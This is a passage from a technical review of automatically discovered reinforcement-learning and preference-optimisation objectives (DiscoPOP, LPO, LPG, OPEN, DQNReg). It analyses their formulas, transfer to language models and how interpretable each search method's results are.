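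| Learned on 30% flipped | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The last two rows come from the one-step family with g learned. Most standard errors are below 100, but a few are several hundred. The gains on noisy data are far larger than these errors, and the team tuned the human-designed methods separately for each kind of data. However, all the results for learned objectives come from this one robot task. The published comparison on a second robot, Hopper, covers only existing methods.

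### What the learned objectives look like

The mirror map mattered little. With g fixed, the two-step search recovered DPO, and its objectives scored about the same as DPO on all four kinds of data. The one-step search recovered a variant of CPO. Even when g was learned too, the simplified formulas contained only logarithms of probabilities, although many other maps were possible, so the improvement came from the other parts of the objective. In the grid world, by contrast, the learned map beat the negative entropy. The parametrisation may partly explain why the search returned the logarithm here, if the logarithm was as easy to reach as it was in the earlier network.

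The CPO variant learned with 10% of labels flipped scored 3,813 on that data, while the CPO baseline scored 2,967. If the variant is CPO with different coefficients, running CPO with those coefficients should close the gap. Alfano and colleagues did not report this run, which would be a grade 3 test of the simplification.

They also say that the search gave the imitation term a low weight for noisy data and a high weight for mixed-quality data, and that this confirms that imitation protects against noise. As printed, the weights support the opposite conclusion. The sentence probably has the two cases reversed, because the variant learned on mixed-quality data fell to −3,967 with 30% of labels flipped, and SimPO, which has no imitation term, failed in much the same way.

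For the objectives with a learned g, they published two simplified formulas. With d = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and written as quantities to maximise, these are

mixed quality: 0.82·log π(y_w) + 1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³

30% flipped: 0.82·log π(y_w) + max(1.39d², 0.12d)

Most human-designed losses push hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and push less once the ranking is right. The mixed-quality formula pushes harder on pairs the model already ranks correctly (7.3 at d = 2) than on misranked pairs (4.7 at d = −2). Both are stronger than its push of 1.7 at d = 0.

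The noisy formula needs a correction. As printed, the square also grows as d becomes more negative, so the objective would reward the model for moving further towards the rejected trajectory. This contradicts the team's description, in which misranked pairs receive only the imitation term. Applying the square only to positive d would match that description, because the comparison term would then be zero for every misranked pair. The earlier network included a function of this shape among its building blocks.

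Ignoring misranked pairs makes sense if most of them are mislabelled, which depends on how well the agent already ranks pairs. Training starts from the original agent, which presumably assigns higher probability to its own trajectories than to the target agent's. Early in training, the correctly labelled pairs may therefore be the misranked ones, and the imitation term would have to reverse the ranking before the comparison term could help. Plotting d separately for flipped and unflipped pairs during training would test this.

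Alfano and colleagues report no training runs with either simplified formula, so this part of their explanation remains at grade 1. Their better evidence is from hand-designed objectives. RRHF, a method similar to SLiC, stops optimising a pair of trajectories as soon as the chosen one is more likely. SLiC continues until the chosen one is ahead by a margin, and the linear objective never stops. On the base data, RRHF scored 2,789, SLiC 3,255 and the linear objective 3,774, and the order was the same on the other three kinds of data. SLiC and the linear objective differ only in the cutoff, so this is grade 4 evidence that, on this task, continuing to optimise pairs the agent already ranks correctly improves the score.

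### From the robot to language models

The learned objectives themselves did not improve language models. The CPO variants performed about as well as CPO, and the objectives with a learned g performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the latter overfitted to the robot task, where the data cover the possible situations well. They also note that the search tested the objectives only on log-probabilities between about −14 and −8.

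The mixed-quality formula helps explain this failure. Within that range, d is at most 6, where the push is about 45. Two long answers from a language model could easily differ by 50 in total log-probability, which would make the push about 2,700. The objective would keep rewarding the model for widening an already large gap.

What Alfano and colleagues carried over was their interpretation. They wrote a new objective by hand, the one mentioned earlier that shifts from imitation to comparison:

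(1 − α(t))·log π(y_w) + α(t)·log σ(βd − γ)

Here t is the fraction of training completed. The second term is SimPO's, and its margin γ makes the push fade later. Their three hand-chosen schedules for α(t) were t, t² and σ(20(t − 0.75)). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Mistral, and had another language model compare the answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the win percentage, with the length-adjusted figure in brackets.

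| Objective | Gemma, first dataset | Gemma, second dataset | Mistral, first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| New, α = t | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| New, α = t² | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
| New, sigmoid schedule | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

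The sigmoid schedule had the highest raw win rate in all three columns. After adjustment for length, it led DPO by about one point in two columns and trailed it by two points in the third.

Successful transfer of a learned objective would have shown only that the objective was good. A hand-written loss based on an explanation is potentially a stronger test of that explanation, because only the explanation carries over to the new setting. But the loss's success supports the explanation only if the parts described in the explanation are responsible for that success.

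Alfano and colleagues tested some of those parts on Gemma. Raising SimPO's margin from 0 to 10, which keeps the push strong for longer, increased the win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on the first dataset but made no difference on the second. The standard errors on these win rates are about 1.6 points. Adding an imitation term to SimPO with a margin of 1 left the win rate about the same on the first dataset (30.6% to 30.3%) and raised it from 27.5% to 35.1% on the second. They conclude that every insight from the robot transfers to language models, but each of these two changes helped on only one dataset.

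The schedules are a more serious problem, because using the robot to choose one would have meant choosing the worst one for language models. On the robot, α = t² was the best of the three on all four kinds of data, followed by α = t and then the sigmoid. On language models the order was reversed in every column, with or without the length adjustment.

The sigmoid schedule's success may come partly from the learning rate. The schedule's weight on comparison is under 1% halfway through training, 50% three-quarters of the way through and over 99% at the end. In a run of four passes over the data, this is close to three passes of imitation followed by one of SimPO, which is how the team trained the SimPO baseline. But they used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ for the baseline's final pass and 5×10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher, for the new objective. Training the SimPO baseline with the higher rate in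 its final pass would show how much of the lead comes from the objective.

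## How the search method affects what can be read

LPG is hard to read and DiscoPOP is easy, but they differ in more than their search method. LPG is a whole update rule with a memory, while DiscoPOP's loss depends on a single number. Separating the effect of the search method from that of the component requires running several methods on the same component, as Goldie and colleagues did in their 2025 comparison.

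### Five methods and five components

They compared five ways of producing an algorithm:

- Black-box learning trains a neural network, using meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for everything else.
- Same-size distillation trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's outputs.
- Smaller distillation does the same with layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation uses an evolutionary search over formulas to find one that reproduces the outputs.
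- In language-model proposal, o3-mini writes a function, receives its score and tries again.

A sixth method, which searches directly over formulas and scores each one by how well agents learn with it, was left out because it needs too many training runs and a GPU cannot easily run many differently structured programs in parallel.

The five components were LPO's drift function, LPG, the learned optimiser OPEN with and without a memory, and a simpler optimiser called No Features. No Features receives only a weight's current value, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient. The researchers did not try symbolic distillation on the components with a memory, or language-model proposal on LPG.

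For each component without a memory, the researchers ran one search on the simulated robot Ant and another on four MinAtar games. They then tested the learned components on those games, four Brax robots, the pole-balancing task CartPole and the survival game Craftax-Classic. LPG was learned in grid worlds and transferred to MinAtar, and OPEN with a memory was an already published optimiser. Every test used 16 seeds, and the main score was the average of the middle half of the results. But each search ran only once, so the 16 seeds measure how much agents vary under one finished rule, and a gap between two methods could still come from a lucky search.

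### One drift function, five results

The drift function is the easiest component to compare across the five methods, because each method produces a penalty computed from the same two quantities, the probability ratio r and the advantage A.

| Method | Result | Size | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Network | 128 hidden units, about 1,000 weights | Plot it over r and A |
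| Same-size distillation | Network | The same | Plot it |
| Smaller distillation | Network | 64 hidden units, about 500 weights | Plot it |
| Symbolic distillation | Formula | At most 40 symbols | Plot it, simplify it, differentiate it |
| Language-model proposal | Commented Python function | A few lines of arithmetic | Read off where the penalty starts and how fast it grows |

Goldie and colleagues plotted the slopes of all these penalties, so even the networks have a complete description at grade 1. The networks also have an advantage over the readable forms, because LPO's architecture guarantees a valid drift function whatever the weights, while someone has to check that a formula or a piece of code is valid.

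The formula from Ant takes some work to check. As printed, it contains nested minima and disguised constants, such as |(−0.80)²| / |0.50|, which is just 1.28. It simplifies to

f = [ tanh(tanh²(log r)) + 0.98·(log r)² ] / max( tanh(0.19·|A|), max(0.50 − A, 1 − r, 0.53)/1.28 )

The penalty is valid because its numerator is zero with zero slope at r = 1 and positive everywhere else, and its denominator is always positive. With A = −1, the push on the action reverses near r = 0.79, which resembles the rollback in the original LPO. With A = 1, it reverses near r = 1.13, before PPO would stop pushing. The upward push reverses at some ratio unless the advantage is above about 2.4. If the printed formula is the whole penalty, it has LPO's rollback but lacks LPO's optimism for most actions.

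Either the new search on Ant learned a different penalty from the one in the original LPO, or the copying distorted it. Distortion is a real risk because the copying matches the penalty's values, while only its slope affects how agents are trained. If the error in the copied value grows by 0.01 as r rises by 0.02, the slope is off by 0.5.

In symbolic distillation, the software that searches for formulas has its own rule for balancing simplicity and accuracy. Goldie and colleagues instead used the most accurate formula, because they found that it consistently trained better agents than simpler formulas did.

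The language model's search on Ant started from PPO's penalty, which scored 0.970. The first proposal raised an error, and the corrected version scored 0.975, about half a percent higher. No later proposal beat it, so the chosen function is the first proposal that ran without an error.

The published part of the log includes something close to an ablation. The chosen function penalises a change only in the direction that the advantage favours. The next proposal applies the same penalty in both directions and scored 0.941. If the difference in score is larger than the noise, it matters that the penalty is one-sided, as it does in PPO.

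The proposal after that multiplied |A| by

1 − exp(−((r − 1)/ε)⁴)

and scored only 0.630. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, this penalty reverses the push at about r = 1.07, so it holds the policy much closer to the old one than PPO does. Beyond about r = 1.35 the penalty levels off and barely restrains the policy at all. The model's stated reason mentions neither effect. It explains why the function is smooth, never negative and flat at r = 1, which are the conditions in the prompt for a valid drift function. The reasons for the other proposals in the log are much the same: they explain why a function is allowed, and say little about why an agent should learn better with it.

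### How interpretability was judged

Goldie and colleagues rated each method's interpretability as low, medium or high, and say these ratings are subjective. They also rated each method's cost and how well it handles complicated components.

| Rating | Black-box learning | Same-size distillation | Smaller distillation | Symbolic distillation | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Bad | Bad | Bad | Medium | Good |
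| Handling of complicated components | Best | Good | Good | Bad | Medium |
| New experience needed | High | None | None | None | Low |
| Speed of the search | Slow | Slow | Medium | Medium to slow | Fast |
| Speed of the finished rule | Slow | Slow | Medium | Fast | Fast |

Formulas rank below the language model's code because their many constants can obscure what they do and the language model explains its proposals in words. The ratings reasonably describe how pleasant each result is to read, but giving each method a single rating hides a large difference between components. LPG and a drift network with two underlying variables are both rated "bad", although the drift network fits on a single map and LPG has far too many inputs for one.

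No one tested how well readers understood the results. A test could show people a penalty and ask whether it raises or lowers an action's probability at a given r and A, or which term they could delete without harm. A method would rate highly if people could use its results to answer correctly.

Later work has improved measures of performance more than measures of interpretability. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, which generates tasks for AI agents that design algorithms. Each task lets the agent change some parts of a training program, fixes the rest, and hides the datasets used for the final test. These tasks would suit a repeat of the 2025 comparison on many more components. DiscoGen can score a result by its final performance, energy use or speed, but not by whether anyone can explain it.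 In the paper's experiments, algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on those used to develop them.

### Where a readable form cost performance

For the drift function, the automatic formulas caused no noticeable loss of performance. The language model's functions lost some performance in the search environments but transferred better. Their access to PPO's clipping setting is unlikely to explain the better transfer, because ε was 0.2 in every environment. A more likely reason, which Goldie and colleagues also give, is that the functions stayed close to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks.

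With No Features, the language model's optimisers were the most readable result and performed far better than the others, both in the search environments and in new ones. The network trained on Ant failed to learn, and its copies did not fix this. The comparison favours the optimisers, though, because they started from plain gradient descent with a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments. The researchers acknowledge that this tuning leaks a little information from the test environments.

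As described earlier, both readable forms failed for OPEN without a memory, which has about 20 inputs. Because they are readable, one can at least see what went wrong. The formula distilled on Ant changes every weight by −0.00041 plus random noise, regardless of the gradient's direction, so an agent cannot learn using this formula.

The faults in the language model's function for Ant are less obvious. It multiplies each step by 1 minus the layer's depth. The prompt defines depth as 0 in the first layer and 1 in the last, so the last layer never changes. The function also divides by a measure of the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, which makes the step ten million times larger if the neuron is inactive. The idea may have come from the prompt's example, which divided by the same quantity. Removing each factor in turn would show which one harms performance.

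Even copying the version of OPEN with a memory into another network failed. The copies trained on sequences of 20 or 100 steps, but the optimiser has to work over a whole training run, which can last tens of thousands of steps. The language model's near-copy of Adam transferred to new environments better than the original network did, again with a tuned learning rate.

Making a component readable therefore sacrificed little performance when it had few inputs and a good hand-designed version already existed, but much more when the inputs were numerous and unusual. The effects of the number of inputs and their unfamiliarity are hard to separate here. Gradients and running averages are common in the text that language models learn from, while measures of silent neurons are rare, so o3-mini might have handled 20 familiar inputs.

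Goldie and colleagues draw four guidelines from the results:

- If a component has few inputs, or inputs that a language model can understand, ask a language model for proposals. This requires a good function to start from and a chance to tune settings in the new environment, and the result will probably do worse than a network in the environments used for the search.
- If such a starting function exists, prefer a language model to symbolic distillation, which is unlikely to improve performance.
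- Try copying any learned network without a long memory into another of the same size, since this needs no new experience and sometimes improves transfer.
- If a component has many inputs, use a network.

The second guideline goes against an earlier suggestion that formulas should transfer better than networks because they are simpler. In these experiments, simplicity helped mainly when the search also had a well-tested starting point.

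### Code that people can follow but not explain

The meaning of a line of code sometimes depends on facts outside the function. The language model's No Features optimiser for Ant averages two inputs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a comment describes the second, m_0_999, as very long-term momentum, which is what such a name usually means. But the prompt defines this input as 0.999 times the current gradient plus 0.001 times the old average, which makes it almost identical to the current gradient. The comment is right only if the prompt's definition is wrong, and a reader can't tell from the function which is correct.

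Li and colleagues found worse mismatches in the programs from their own search. All 17 winning programs for soft actor-critic contain a branch for a different kind of training that never runs. In three of the four DQN programs, the comments present a new way of combining two value estimates as the main change, but the surrounding code supplies only one estimate, so this part never runs either. The LunarLander program is described as gradually changing the discount factor, but the code for this is also in a branch that never runs. To avoid being misled, Li and colleagues traced which lines the training program executes instead of trusting the comments.

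Even a line of code that runs can do the opposite of what a reader would expect. The winning PPO program for the one-legged robot Hopper reverses the sign of the usual entropy bonus, so it penalises entropy. The program still raised the average return from 1,920 to 3,526. The penalty may be too weak to matter, it may do harm that the other changes outweigh, or it may help. Changing the sign back and retraining could show which is true, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

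Sixteen of the 17 soft actor-critic winners replaced the squared error with a loss that limits the influence of large errors, and eight of the nine PPO and DQN winners did something similar. This repetition makes it more likely that the change is useful, but a language model may also propose such losses often because they are well known. Counting how often they appear among the rejected programs would show how much of the pattern comes from selection. The published ablations remove parts of the search, so they do not measure what this loss contributes to a finished program.

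*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* tests a change to a finished rule. One of the paper's two best rules, CG-FPD, uses a learned model of the environment to make short plans and trains the policy to imitate them. The search had banned value functions, which could have hurt the rule because its plans look only a few steps ahead. When the researchers added a value estimate at the end of each plan, the best return fell on all three tasks they report, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, though results varied less between seeds. This is evidence against the idea that CG-FPD was missing a value function, although the researchers had tuned its settings without one. The test doesn't show which of the rule's existing parts make it work.

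In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) found a short formula using the direct search over formulas that Goldie and colleagues ruled out. The search ran on 300 processors for about three days and evaluated around 20,000 candidate losses. Starting from random formulas and using two simple tasks, CartPole and LunarLander, it rediscovered the standard temporal-difference loss. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount factor.

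Starting from DQN instead, the search found a loss that they named DQNReg:

δ² + 0.1·Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of an action's value and δ is the difference between that estimate and its temporal-difference target. In ten repeats of the search, four reached the top score. Two of these found DQNReg, and the other two found formulas that Co-Reyes and colleagues call less interpretable. Since the search method and the score were the same, it was partly luck whether the result was easy to read.

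The extra term improved scores in the search. DQNReg scored 3.907, the same loss with a coefficient of 1 scored 2.8, and plain DQN scored 2.28. Co-Reyes and colleagues say the term helps because DQN tends to overestimate values. When they compared the agents' estimates with true values, DQN's were often too high, while DQNReg's were far too low and never became accurate. But double DQN, a hand-designed method that avoids overestimation, had more accurate estimates and still did worse than DQNReg on several tasks, so avoiding overestimates cannot be the whole explanation.

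The DQNReg formula suggests another explanation. For a fixed target Y, the loss is lowest at Q = Y − 0.05. If the agent stores its values in a table, this has the same effect as subtracting 0.05 from every reward. In a grid world where most steps give no reward, the values of actions the agent has tried without success would fall below those of actions it has not tried, which would encourage it to explore. This would fit the results on three grid worlds, where DQNReg solved tasks on which the other methods never earned any reward. One could test this by training ordinary DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward and counting how many new states it visits.
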